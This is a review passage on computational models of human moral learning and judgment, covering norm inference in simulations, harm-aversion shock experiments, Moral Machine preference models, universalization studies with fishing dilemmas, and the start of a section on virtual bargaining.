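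Each agent wants apples for itself and is also penalized for breaking a norm. Norms are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition forbids an action that has a particular result, such as moving onto a square that holds apples in someone else's territory. An obligation requires an agent to reach a goal by a deadline once a trigger occurs. For example, a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps when more than 30% of it is dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan combined such elements with different numerical thresholds to generate 68 possible norms for the learner to consider.

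The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and follows them while pursuing their own interests. It then does a kind of inverse planning, treating behaviour that looks bad for the agent as evidence of a norm. Suppose a hungry agent would avoid a neighbour's apples with probability 0.9 if a norm protected them and 0.3 if none did. Each time the learner sees an agent avoid them, the odds that the norm exists triple. A learner who started at 5% would reach 93% after five such observations, without seeing anyone break the norm or get punished.

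With three experienced agents to watch, the learner acquired most of their five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error from sanctions need millions. It had trouble learning that farmers were obliged to pay the cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after their cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the norm didn't exist, and its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4 at the end.

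The learner also inferred many norms that nobody held. With all five real norms in force, it inferred 83% of them with confidence, but only 32% of the norms it confidently inferred were real. One reason is that it treated side effects as rules. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved while the river was more than 55% dirty, and the learner inferred a ban on moving then. Another reason is that it updated its belief in each norm separately to save computation. Cleaners who respond to 30% dirt also respond to 40%, so the learner accepted overlapping rules even though one of them made the others unnecessary. The size principle avoids this mistake by weighing the hypotheses against each other.

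Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew no norms. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. The prohibition applied to all six agents at every step, so a newcomer had five others to learn from. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a newcomer in that role had a single example to follow. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which uncertain norms to obey, and they often abandoned an obligation halfway, which gave others even less behavior to observe.

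This suggests another reason rules against doing harm might be more common than duties to prevent it. Even if both were equally easy to understand, people would have more chances to see others comply with a prohibition. The simulation is weak evidence for this because only its obligations were tied to particular roles, and a duty that falls on everyone might last much longer.

In a last experiment, three learners that started with no norms came to agree on some by tentatively following possible norms and observing each other. Many of these norms served no purpose, but they could persist as well as useful ones because the learners disliked breaking any norm they believed in. People can also question norms that they have learned. May's example is the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people. It happened across age groups and religious denominations, so little of it can be explained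 by children learning new rules from their parents. He thinks a larger factor was that people who loved a gay relative or friend noticed that this conflicted with their general disapproval. Models that learn rules from examples have no step in which a learner notices such a conflict.

### Whether moral rules must still be innate

The size principle considerably weakens the claim that children hear too little to learn the limits of moral rules. A learner can infer from a few examples, without being told, that a rule does not cover omissions, provided it is already considering the right hypotheses.

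Nativists can use that proviso to argue their case. Partington and colleagues note, citing research on word learning, that if every logically possible hypothesis were equally probable beforehand, the size principle would always select the one that covers only the examples heard so far. A child told off for throwing a red truck, a doll and a cup would learn not to throw those three things. Something must already have excluded most of the possible rules. The modellers did this by allowing only two hypotheses in the island experiment and 68 in the apple game. A child who compares an act-based rule with a consequence-based one must also be able to distinguish what an agent does from what the agent lets happen. But this distinction, like the one between means and side effects, is useful well outside morality, so an innate grasp of it would not amount to an innate rule about harm.

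Nativists have a better objection, which is that the formula assumes adults draw their complaints at random from everything the rule covers. Partington and colleagues state this assumption in the conference version of their study. According to research they cite, young children mostly hear "no!" and "don't!", which adults say in response to whatever the child happens to be doing. A mother who holds the broad rule about toys but only ever notices acts will complain about the same three acts, with the same probability, as a mother who holds the narrow rule. The evidence then favours neither rule, so the odds are 1 to 1 instead of 27 to 1. A child who still infers the narrow rule has either misjudged how the examples arise or has a prior preference for act-based rules.

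The experiments can't settle which of these is right, because most of the participants were adults, who have had a lifetime to form overhypotheses. Among the children, the five- and six-year-olds did not use group size in judging who had broken the rule, although even three-year-olds understand some subtle features of rules. The five- and six-year-olds probably have the statistical ability, since in an earlier study by Kushnir and others, three- and four-year-olds saw someone pick blue flowers out of a box of mostly red circles and inferred that the person liked blue flowers. But nobody has shown that children of that age use this ability to learn that a rule covers acts and not omissions.

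The size principle also doesn't explain why the adults' rules are act-based. Nichols answers that such rules are easier to follow and enforce. May replies that nativists could say the same about the distant past, when groups with act-based rules would have cooperated better and outcompeted others. He suggests artificial intelligence as a test, since it would count against Nichols if machines in the same conditions as children failed to learn moral rules. But such a failure would be hard to interpret, because the machines might have lacked the concepts that children bring to the task.

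## Learning how much other people's welfare counts

A child who knows not to break other people's toys still has to learn how much to give up for other people, and for whom. Several models treat this as finding weights in a utility function. The function multiplies each person's welfare by a weight, and the larger the weight, the more the decision-maker will give up to protect that person.

### The price of a shock

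The simplest of these weights is κ, the aversion to harm in the equation V = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs, which Yu and colleagues use for choices between money and electric shocks. A person is indifferent between two options when V is zero, so that (1 − κ) × Δm equals κ × Δs. Rearranging gives the smallest payment for which the person will accept one more shock:

switching price = Δm / Δs = κ / (1 − κ)

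When money is measured in pounds, a κ of 0.3 means a price of about 43p per shock, and a κ of 0.6 means £1.50. If κ is zero, the person would accept any number of shocks for a penny, and as κ approaches 1, the price rises without limit. The value of κ depends on the unit of money, so the same price of 43p corresponds to a κ of 0.98 when money is measured in pence.

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues measured these prices with real shocks in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014). Medical Xpress' *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014) describes the procedure. The researchers randomly divided 160 adults into deciders and receivers, paired them anonymously, and matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold. Each decider made 150 to 160 choices, half about shocks to themselves and half about shocks to the receiver, and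 always got the money. One choice might be between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. The extra £5 comes to £1.67 per extra shock, so a decider with a κ of 0.6 would usually accept it, and one with a κ of 0.7 (a price of £2.33) would usually refuse. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

In the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, deciders gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the stranger. On average, they wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger.

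People therefore wanted more money to add a shock than they would pay to remove one. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) account for this in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* by multiplying every loss, whether less money or more shocks, by a loss-aversion factor λ. The price of adding a shock is then λ × κ / (1 − κ), and the price of removing one is κ / (1 − κ) divided by λ. The average prices from 2014 fit a κ of about 0.20 for oneself and 0.31 for the stranger, with λ between 1.1 and 1.2.

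The 2015 study had two drug experiments, with 89 and 86 volunteers who each made 172 choices. The model correctly predicted 84% of the choices in the first experiment and 85% in the second. People who took a placebo again paid more to spare the stranger, though only by about 10p per shock. Citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, raised the amount people would pay to prevent a shock from 35p to 60p for themselves and from 44p to 73p for the stranger. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, reduced the difference between self and stranger until it was no longer significant. Neither drug changed people's pain thresholds, so the drugs seem to have changed the weight people gave to pain rather than the pain itself.

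Crockett and her co-workers suggest that people value a stranger's comfort above their own because they are unsure how bad the shocks are for someone else and want to avoid inflicting something intolerable. This would also explain why the people who favoured the stranger most tended to take longer to decide for the stranger than for themselves.

The preference depends heavily on the situation. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 people the usual choices and added a version in which choosing more shocks meant losing less money. People were more averse to harming the stranger than themselves when money could be gained, but not when it could be lost. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment when its 46 participants took a placebo. The equation does not predict this change because it includes only the difference in money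 between the two options, which can be the same in both versions. Zhang and colleagues could describe the change by fitting a separate κ to each version, but this did not explain it. They argue that people are less likely to see the choice as harming someone for profit when they are trying to avoid a loss. In support of this, the hormone oxytocin made people more likely to describe the task as harming others and restored the preference for sparing the stranger.

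κ measures how someone treats a particular kind of trade, not their general concern for others. The deciders in the 2014 experiment could donate some of their winnings to charity at the end, and on average they gave only 20%.

### Utilities that contain other people's utilities

Most of the people whose welfare matters to a child are relatives, friends and neighbours rather than anonymous strangers, and these people also care about each other. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) propose a way for a child to learn how much weight to give each of them.

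Their theory uses recursive utility, in which a person's utility depends on other people's utilities as well as on what the person gets directly. Suppose Anna gives a weight of 0.5 to her sister Beth's utility, and Beth gives the same weight to her friend Carl's. If Carl's utility rises by 8, Beth's rises by 4 and Anna's by 2, even if Anna has never met Carl.

The effects can also run in a circle. If the sisters care about each other equally, then

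Anna's utility = Anna's own gain + 0.5 × Beth's utility

Beth's utility = Beth's own gain + 0.5 × Anna's utility

When Beth gains 3 and Anna gains nothing directly, the solution is 4 for Beth and 2 for Anna. Beth ends up with more than her own gain because she is pleased that Anna is pleased. (If both weights were 1, the two utilities would push each other up forever, so the modeller has to keep them smaller.)

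Recursive utility implies that people should come to care about things that matter only to someone they love. *Moral alchemy* (2017) tested this in two experiments. Participants considered a behaviour that a loved one cared about more than they did. Wearing shoes in a grandmother's house might be an example. Compared with the same behaviour outside a caring relationship, they were more likely to infer that third parties would see it as wrong, and they rated it as more morally important. These results fit recursive utility but don't test its arithmetic, because a simple rule to respect the wishes of people one loves would predict the same direction of change.

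A child can't learn a separate weight for every person's welfare. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) summarises the theory as attaching weights to abstract concepts, such as kin or a reciprocal relationship. Suppose a child gives a weight of 0.6 to kin, 0.3 to other members of her group and 0.1 to strangers. She can then apply the kin weight to a newborn cousin she has never met. A benefit of 10 units to the cousin is worth 6 to her, and a benefit of 15 units to a stranger is worth 1.5, so it would take five such strangers to outweigh the cousin.

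The child learns the weights from other people's choices, by inverse planning. If her mother gives up £6 so that her brother can have £10, the mother's weight for her brother is probably above 0.6. If the mother refuses the same trade for a neighbour, her weight for the neighbour is probably below 0.6. By combining such inferences across several adults, the child can estimate how much weight people in her community generally give to others' welfare.

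The child can know the mother's weights without having a reason to adopt them. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* adds such a reason by introducing meta-values, which are preferences about what one's own weights should be. An external meta-value favours agreement with other people's values, and an internal one favours consistency with the learner's own attachments. Models of rule learning lack this step from knowing to adopting.

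Suppose a woman has learned from her parents to give the welfare of some group's members a weight of 0.1. She then makes a close friend from that group, whose welfare she weights at 0.8. If her upbringing counts as much as four friendships, her weight for the whole group becomes the average, (4 × 0.1 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.24. Her children, who learn by watching her, start from 0.24 instead of 0.1. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors use this kind of process to explain why moral values sometimes change greatly within a few generations and sometimes much more slowly.

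The woman could make her values consistent just as easily by deciding that her friend is an exception, which would leave her weight for the group at 0.1. People sometimes change their weight for a group and sometimes make an exception, and a theory of moral change needs to predict which they will do. The preference for consistency alone doesn't predict this.

### Filling in a person's values from the group's

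Kim and colleagues applied the framework to a much larger dataset from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when every option kills someone. Each session has 13 scenarios, which draw on 20 kinds of character, including a dog, a pregnant woman and a male executive. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers.

The model gives a weight to each of 18 features, such as being female, old or a doctor. For each of the two choices, it adds up the weights of everyone that choice would save, counting a female doctor both as female and as a doctor. A logistic function then turns the difference between the two sums into a probability that the visitor will make the car swerve.

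Thirteen answers are far too few to estimate 18 weights for one person. The hierarchical Bayesian model solves this by assuming that each person's weights are drawn from a distribution for their group, such as a country. It estimates the individual weights and the group distribution together, so each person's answers help estimate the weights of others in the group.

In a simplified version, suppose that members of a group spare the young person in 75% of choices between one young and one old pedestrian. Suppose also that the amount they differ from each other gives the group average the same weight as eight of a person's own answers. The model then treats each member as if they had already given eight answers, six for the young person and two for the old one.

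| A person's own answers | Rate of sparing the young, from those answers alone | Estimate with the group's help |
|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 75% |
| 1, which spared the old person | 0% | 6/9 = 67% |
| 4, of which 1 spared the young person | 25% | 7/12 = 58% |
| 40, of which 10 spared the young person | 25% | 16/48 = 33% |

When a person has given few answers, the model's estimate for them comes almost entirely from the group average, and the group's influence fades as answers accumulate. How much the average should count depends on how alike the group's members are, which the model also learns. If they nearly all agreed, the average might count as much as 80 answers, and a single answer in favour of the old person would lower the estimate only to 74%.

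Kim and colleagues use a normal distribution of weights in place of these counts, and they estimate which weights are correlated. For example, a person who always saves infants probably values pregnant women highly too, even if none has appeared in that person's scenarios. As an illustration, they inferred the weights of 99 Danish visitors, and of the Danish group as a whole, from 1,287 answers.

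To test predictions, they sampled up to 128 people from a pool of 10,000, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The hierarchical model's accuracy improved as the sample grew. A model with separate weights for each person but no group did not improve, because it estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone. The hierarchical model also predicted better than models that gave everyone the same weights, so differences between individuals mattered too. The test treated the whole sample as one group, so it doesn't show whether knowing someone's country would improve predictions.

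Response times provide some independent support. Among 1,727 American visitors, answers took longer when the model's predicted probability of swerving was near 50%. People who compare the values of two outcomes and find close comparisons hard would show this pattern, but people torn between two rules would presumably hesitate too.

### Using a neural network to find what is missing

A model that adds up weights can make systematic errors. In a very large dataset, looking at the model's largest errors is a poor way to find them, because the largest errors are often flukes. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* gives an example from 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. In one scenario, the car is heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. Over 99% of the 649 respondents chose to kill the people, but only 11% to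 26% did so in 44 closely similar scenarios, so something was probably wrong with the data for the scenario with the dog and three cats.

The researchers therefore trained a neural network, a flexible model that learns patterns without any theory of how people decide, and compared their simple model with the network's predictions instead of with the raw answers. The network learns from all the similar scenarios together, which smooths out flukes in the answers. Where its predictions differ from the simple model's, the simple model has probably missed a real pattern.

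They started with a hybrid model that adds up weights for the characters in a group, then subtracts a penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. Its predictions were far off when the car was heading for a person who was crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally. The two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between person and animal. In one such scenario, it predicted that 30% of people would save the human, but 70% did. The researchers fixed this by adding a bonus for saving humans over animals, regardless of the crossing signal or which group the car is heading toward. They repeated the process three more times, adding features and combinations of features.

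| Model | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Weights for characters only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of weights and penalties | 75.6% |
| Final model, after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The final model matches the network, and a reader can inspect every number in it. Together, the additions after the hybrid model improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so they hardly matter for most scenarios, though they matter a great deal for a few. Those scenarios led the researchers to three effects, which they tested in new experiments.

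Participants saved a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people over a dog. They were somewhat lenient toward children who crossed illegally, but less so when an adult was crossing with them, perhaps because the adult should have known better. Three of the four differences that the researchers predicted here were statistically significant.

The remaining effect concerns roads without a crossing signal, where participants treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as about halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian, but a man or a large person almost as if they were crossing illegally. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which people assume the worst about whoever they are less inclined to save. This is close to Alicke's account of blame, and an equation that treats fault as simply one of its inputs cannot represent it.

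### Shortcuts in choosing who gets a kidney

A model that predicts well may still describe a way of thinking that nobody uses. Adding up 18 weighted features is hard, and people often simplify. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to infer these simplifications from the choices of individual people, 15 in one dataset and 40 in another. Each participant saw pairs of patients and decided which one should get an available kidney. In the smaller dataset, the descriptions gave each patient's number of dependents, the years of life the transplant would add, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes.

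The model first edits each feature, turning the raw number into a score, and then adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals. In ordinary logistic regression the score is always proportional to the number, so if one dependent is worth 0.5, three are worth 1.5. Cousins and colleagues let the score follow any curve that never changes direction, and they let one feature affect the score of another. A person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents could then give 0 for none and, say, 1 for any other number. That person would give a patient with three dependents the same score on this feature as a patient with one, whereas the proportional model would give the patient with three a higher score.

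One participant, P4, seems to have reasoned much like this. Having one dependent rather than none affected P4's choices far more than having two rather than one, past crimes had little effect, and extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's choices in new pairs, compared with 76% for logistic regression, which did not capture the threshold at one dependent or the interaction between dependents and years of life.

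That difference is small, and the averages are even closer. The best version of the two-stage model averaged 90% in both datasets, and logistic regression averaged 90% and 89%. Choices alone therefore provide very little evidence that participants used the shortcuts. Tests on simulated decision-makers, whose rules the researchers wrote themselves, provide better evidence for the model. It recovered thresholds that logistic regression could not represent and averaged 89%, compared with 85% for logistic regression. This shows that the method can find shortcuts when they exist. To show that P4 used them, researchers would need evidence besides P4's choices, such as P4's own account of those choices.

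### What a weight leaves unexplained

The main objection to all these models is that a weight can predict what people choose without explaining why they think an act is wrong. A κ of 0.31 fits a person who pities the stranger, one who dreads feeling guilty, and one who thinks that profiting from pain is wrong unless the profit is large. A penalty for crossing illegally fits both the view that lawbreakers have given up their claim to protection and the view that they deserve to suffer. Even the "principles" in the Moral Machine models are only fixed amounts added to a sum, so enough lives on the other side could outweigh them.

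Modellers can reply that the weights help them find the reasons, as κ did when Crockett and her co-workers combined it with brain scans. Zhang and colleagues changed gains into losses and found that it matters whether people see themselves as doing harm. The leniency towards children suggests that the penalty for illegal crossing has to do with responsibility, since otherwise it would apply equally to children. But in each case a researcher had to think of a reason and then find a comparison in which it would make a difference. The weights only measured how strong the reason was. Recursive utility explains somewhat more, because the equation itself derives Anna's concern for Carl from her love for Beth.

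People's choices can also differ from their moral judgments. A decider who accepts £10 to give a stranger 20 shocks may still believe this is wrong, but κ reflects only the choice. Visitors to the Moral Machine must pick one of two outcomes, so they can't answer that both or neither are permissible.

Some acts seem wrong even though they don't measurably affect anyone's welfare. If one person cuts across a new lawn, the grass recovers and nobody is worse off, so a weighted sum of everyone's welfare gives no reason to object, however large the weights. Many people would still object, and ask what the lawn would look like if everybody did it.

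## The new fishing hook: asking what if everyone felt free to do it

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "threshold problem" for cases like the new lawn. A few people can do the act without harming anyone, but when too many do it, everyone suffers. The main example is a powerful new fishing hook. A single fisherman who uses it catches more, and the others catch as much as before. If many use it, the fish die out.

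Voting raises a similar puzzle. Many people feel obliged to vote, although one vote almost never changes a national election, not voting is legal and common, and few people feel strongly about someone who stays at home. Asked what is wrong with staying at home, people tend to reply, "What if everybody did that?" Levine and colleagues propose that people who say this are really using universalization to judge the act.

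### How threshold problems differ from other dilemmas

Let U(n) be the total welfare when n people do the act. In a threshold problem, U(n) holds steady while n is small, drops over a limited range, and then stays low because there is little left to lose. In an aggregation problem, such as littering or armed robbery, every additional act lowers U(n) by about the same amount. In a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on, U(n) is high if everybody does the act or nobody does, and low in between.

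The experiments use threshold problems, such as the new fishing hook, because the first person to use the hook harms nobody. Anyone who objects to that first use must have a reason other than immediate harm. The first robbery and the first driver on the wrong side of the road both make someone worse off, so an observer can object to either without thinking about what everybody else might do.

### Universalizing the freedom to act

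The 2020 model has people imagine that everyone feels free to do an action. An early conference abstract on the theory, *What if everybody did that?*, instead has them imagine that everyone in a similar situation does it. If the title's question is taken literally, it is wrong to be a dentist, because a society of dentists would have nobody to grow its food. But everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and nothing goes wrong because few people want to.

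The prediction therefore depends on the number of interested parties, the people who would do the act if they felt no moral constraint. Suppose a lake can support seven of the new hooks. If three people want to use one, they can all feel free to. If ten want to, it is wrong for any of them to start, even the first. The model turns this into a probability with a logistic function:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(t × (U(0) − U(n)) + b))

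Here n is the number of interested parties, so U(0) − U(n) is the welfare lost if they all go ahead. The parameter t controls how strongly the loss affects the judgment, and b is a general leaning towards acceptance (if negative) or rejection (if positive).

Suppose U is 1 for a healthy lake and 0 for an empty one, with t = 3 and b = −1. With three interested parties, the lake stays healthy and the loss in U is 0, so the exponent is 3 × 0 − 1 = −1 and the probability of acceptance is 0.73. With ten, the lake empties and the loss is 1, so the exponent is 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 and the probability falls to 0.12.

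### What the rival models predict

Suppose an eighth hook would empty the lake, and a fisherman called John wants to use one. He knows that nobody else will, though some would like to. The table compares universalization with two outcome-based models, using the same t and b for all three.

| Model | Comparison | No others interested | 7 others interested | 19 others interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
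| Universalization | nobody uses the hook, or everyone interested does | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Outcome | nobody uses the hook, or only John does | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pessimistic outcome | all the interested others use the hook, without John or with him | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The pessimistic model describes someone who doubts that the others will hold back. On this view, John does wrong only if his hook could be the one that empties the lake. If 19 others are using theirs, the fish will run out anyway, so he may as well use his.

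Two further models ignore welfare. A rule-based judge asks only whether a rule forbids the hook, so interest makes no difference. A norm-based judge asks how many people think using it is wrong. Since people who want the hook but refuse to use it may seem to disapprove of it, this model can also predict less approval as interest rises, but the position of the threshold should not matter. (As printed, the norm equation never gives more than 50% approval, even when nobody objects. This is probably a misprint, and the tests do not depend on it.)

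### Changing the interest and the threshold

In the main story, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake. Fewer than three new hooks would do no harm, but more than seven would wipe out the fish by the end of summer. John asks each of the others about the hook. In the low-interest version, none of them wants it. In the high-interest version, all 19 would like it but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows he will be the only one to use it.

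Among 608 participants, 76% of those who read a low-interest version found John's act acceptable, compared with 44% of those who read a high-interest version. These figures pool the fishing story with four similar ones about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams. The outcome, pessimistic and rule models all predict no difference between the two versions.

To test the norm model, Levine and colleagues kept the fishermen's interest in the new hook constant and varied how many hooks the lake could sustain. All the fishermen would like the hook, but they refuse to use it because they are committed to traditional methods, and they don't know about any threshold. Since the same number of people refuse in both versions, the norm model predicts the same judgments in both. However, 51% of participants accepted John's act when more than five hooks would destroy the fish, compared with 93% when any number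 would be safe (n = 250 across both versions).

Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that participants may have feared John's example would tempt the others. That is dangerous only if the others want the hook and the lake is fragile. The researchers told participants that nobody would follow John, and excluded people who failed questions about such premises. But they excluded between 34% and 50% of participants in the fishing studies, which suggests that the premises were difficult to follow or believe. Participants who answered correctly could still have felt uneasy about the risk.

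The reasons people find convincing give some support to universalization. In a separate study, 130 people read 12 short stories about wrongdoing and decided which of four reasons were convincing. For threshold problems, 77% of responses endorsed the reason that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it. Only 32% endorsed unfairness as a reason, and 20% endorsed harm. However, 52% of responses also endorsed the universalizing reason for ordinary harms such as hitting someone, where it is hardly needed. People may accept it as a good reason without having used it to reach their judgment.

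### The tour boat and whose welfare counts

If everyone used the new hook, John would lose his catch, as would the others. Participants might therefore object because his plan would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, an idea some philosophers find in Kant. They might also think he is free-riding, since he gets his bigger catch only because the others hold back.

To separate John's interests from everyone else's, Levine and colleagues wrote a version of the story in which he runs a tour boat and doesn't fish. A new motor oil would increase his profits and could increase the fishermen's too, but the fish would die if too many people used it. John would profit from the oil regardless of what the fishermen did. Approval of his using it still fell, from 71% when the fishermen had no interest in the oil to 42% when they did. This drop did not differ significantly from the one in the original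 story.

In a separate group asked about everyone using the oil, 88% said that John would be no worse off, but only 14% said the same of the whole community. The fall in approval therefore follows the community's welfare, not John's. John's profits don't depend on the fish, which also counts against free-riding in the narrow sense as an explanation. Participants could still object that it is unfair for him to take a benefit that the others give up for the common good. In the high-interest fishing story, 56% of participants endorsed unfairness as a reason, though 86% endorsed universalization.

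### Most people's judgments did not vary

The results so far compare groups, so they don't show how many people universalize. In a further study, each participant judged the fishing story six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested. For some, the damage began after four hooks and the fish were gone at seven. For others, these points came at 10 and 13. Of the 350 people who passed the control questions,

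- 55% always found John's act acceptable,
- 18% never did, and
- 27% changed their judgment with the number of interested people.

The last group, about 95 people, behaved much as the equation predicts. Their approval fell most sharply at around four to seven interested people when the threshold was low, and at around 10 to 13 when it was high. Selecting people whose answers varied guaranteed that their approval would change somehow, but not that the change would move with the threshold, so this shift is good evidence that they were universalizing.

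The model also fitted better when it used ordinary people's estimates of the damage. In the idealized version, welfare stays level until the threshold. A new group of participants expected a slight decline even before the threshold, perhaps because they were unsure where the damage would begin. Replacing the idealized values with their ratings lowered the AIC from 621 to 609. Extra flexibility does not explain the improvement, because both versions have the same two free parameters, t and b. However, both were fitted only to the 27% of participants, and the equation does not describe the others.

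Those who always approved answered as people would if they judged by the actual outcome or knew of no rule against the hook. Those who never approved may also have been thinking about outcomes, since 14.6% of the people who rated the damage believed that even one hook would make things worse. That evidence is only suggestive because the ratings came from different people.

The true share of universalizers could be higher than 27%, because answering nearly the same question six times may have encouraged some people to stick to their first answer. In the experiments where each person judged a single version, changing the interest moved approval by 32 points and changing the threshold moved it by 42. (The paper gives the second figure as about 35, which does not match its own percentages.)

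### What children do

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages, with universalization at the highest. He thought people reached it only as adults, and usually only after studying philosophy. But he assigned people to stages by how they justified their judgments, and a child might follow a principle without being able to explain it.

Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged 4 to 11 in a Boston park. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a stone for his collection from a path that children use to walk home. In one version, nobody else wants a stone. In the other, all the other children want one but have decided to leave the path intact. Jimmy is alone when he takes his, so he can't set an example. On the first story they heard, children were significantly more likely to say "okay" when nobody else was interested, and this difference did not vary detectably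 with age. According to MIT News' *How we make moral decisions*, the children could not explain their judgments.

The effect is small. Of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice. Another 26 allowed Jimmy to take the stone only when nobody else wanted one, and 11 did the reverse. Across both stories, 53% of the children accepted the act when interest was low and 44% when it was high. The stories varied only the level of interest and included no version in which the path could never run out of stones. Children who noticed that the others had decided not to take any, and inferred a norm from that, would have given the same answers.

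Finiasz, Shore and colleagues (2023), in *Children’s Cost-Benefit Analysis About Agents who Act for the Greater Good*, varied the harm instead. They told 90 children aged 6 to 9 about a village that stays dry as long as enough people hold up umbrellas. One villager refuses, and the village stays dry anyway. On a scale from 0 (really not okay) to 3 (really okay), the children rated him 2.34 if a flood would have been minor and 2.09 if it would have been serious. Nothing bad happened in either case, so the difference suggests that they considered what would have happened if more villagers had refused. But both ratings are on the "okay" side of the scale, and when so many villagers refused that a serious flood came, the children rated a single refuser only 0.46. Actual harm mattered far more to them than hypothetical harm. The researchers were still collecting data, and a later paper with the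 same title (Finiasz, Shore and colleagues, 2025) reports on 184 children across this study and a companion one.

### Choosing what to universalize

Before people can ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do something, they have to decide how generally to describe it. If John uses the hook on July 17, the principle might be that everybody may use it, that everybody may use it on July 17, or that everybody named John may use it. Levine and colleagues raise this problem and compare it to inferring a general rule from a single example. The size principle, which favours the narrowest hypothesis that covers the examples, would not help. It would select something like "John may use the hook on July 17", and nearly any act passes the test when described that narrowly.

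Some narrow descriptions are reasonable, such as the principle "use the hook if fewer than three people are using it". Everyone could feel free to follow this without endangering the fish, and it permits what John does. With this principle, the equation gives 0.73 however many people are interested, the same as the outcome model. So some of the 55% who always approved may have universalized too, but with a more careful principle. The experiments can't distinguish these people from those who never universalized, and the model has no step for choosing between the principles, since the modellers supply "use the hook" themselves.

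### How widely people reason this way

Outside threshold problems, people's verdicts are little evidence of whether they universalize. Littering is bad if one person does it and worse if everyone does, so people would condemn it whichever case they considered. In coordination problems, universalization can give badly wrong answers. If everyone in a country would happily switch to driving on the left, the roads would be safe if they all did, so the equation gives 0.73 approval to a lone driver who drives on the left into oncoming traffic. People must be using some other method there, and Levine and colleagues claim only that universalization is one method among several.

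*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies universalization to queues, and *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tests whether reminding language-model agents what would happen if everyone overfished helps them preserve a simulated fishery. Evidence about people is still sparse. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) bases its case for universalization on the 2020 experiments and one study of queues, and Levine co-authored both. A different group ran the umbrella study, but they did not vary how many people were interested. How much universalization differs between cultures is also unknown.

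Only a minority universalized, possibly because it takes effort. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* describes universalization as slow and demanding because it requires a lot of information. Levine told MIT News that a lack of information about the potential harm may be why people often fail to reason this way about climate change. She also said that laws already settle many of these problems, such as whether to pay for the bus. These explanations are plausible for everyday life but don't fit the fishing results well, because participants read how many people wanted the hook and how many hooks the lake could support, and no law covered the case. Many participants may have thought that an act which harms nobody is permissible. Whether the same person universalizes in some cases and not in others is a question for theories of how people choose between methods of judgment.

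The experiments also leave open what people are looking for when they imagine everyone feeling free to act. They may want the rule that produces the most total welfare, or the rule that everyone could agree to. A rule that empties the lake fails both tests, because it lowers total welfare and the fishermen would never agree to it. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a case where an act greatly increases total welfare but one person has good reason to refuse.

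## The blue house: judging by imagined agreement

In virtual bargaining, people act or judge based on what they imagine the affected parties would agree to. That one person's refusal could therefore block the act, however much everyone else gained, unless the others offered something that persuaded the person to agree. Virtual bargaining began as a theory of how people coordinate without talking.

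### Settling on the same choice without a word

Suppose two players each choose A or B without communicating. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria: neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Even when both play B and the first player gets only 1 point, switching alone would leave her with 0. Nash equilibrium therefore can't predict which of the two outcomes the players will settle on.

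In *Virtual bargaining*, Misyak and Chater (2014) argue that players settle on whatever they would have agreed to in open negotiation. The first player would never agree to B, which would give her 9 points fewer than A, while the second gets only 2 fewer by accepting A. Each knows this and knows that the other knows it, so both play A. Misyak and Chater measure how good a bargain is by multiplying the two players' gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution. The product is 90 for A and 11 for B.

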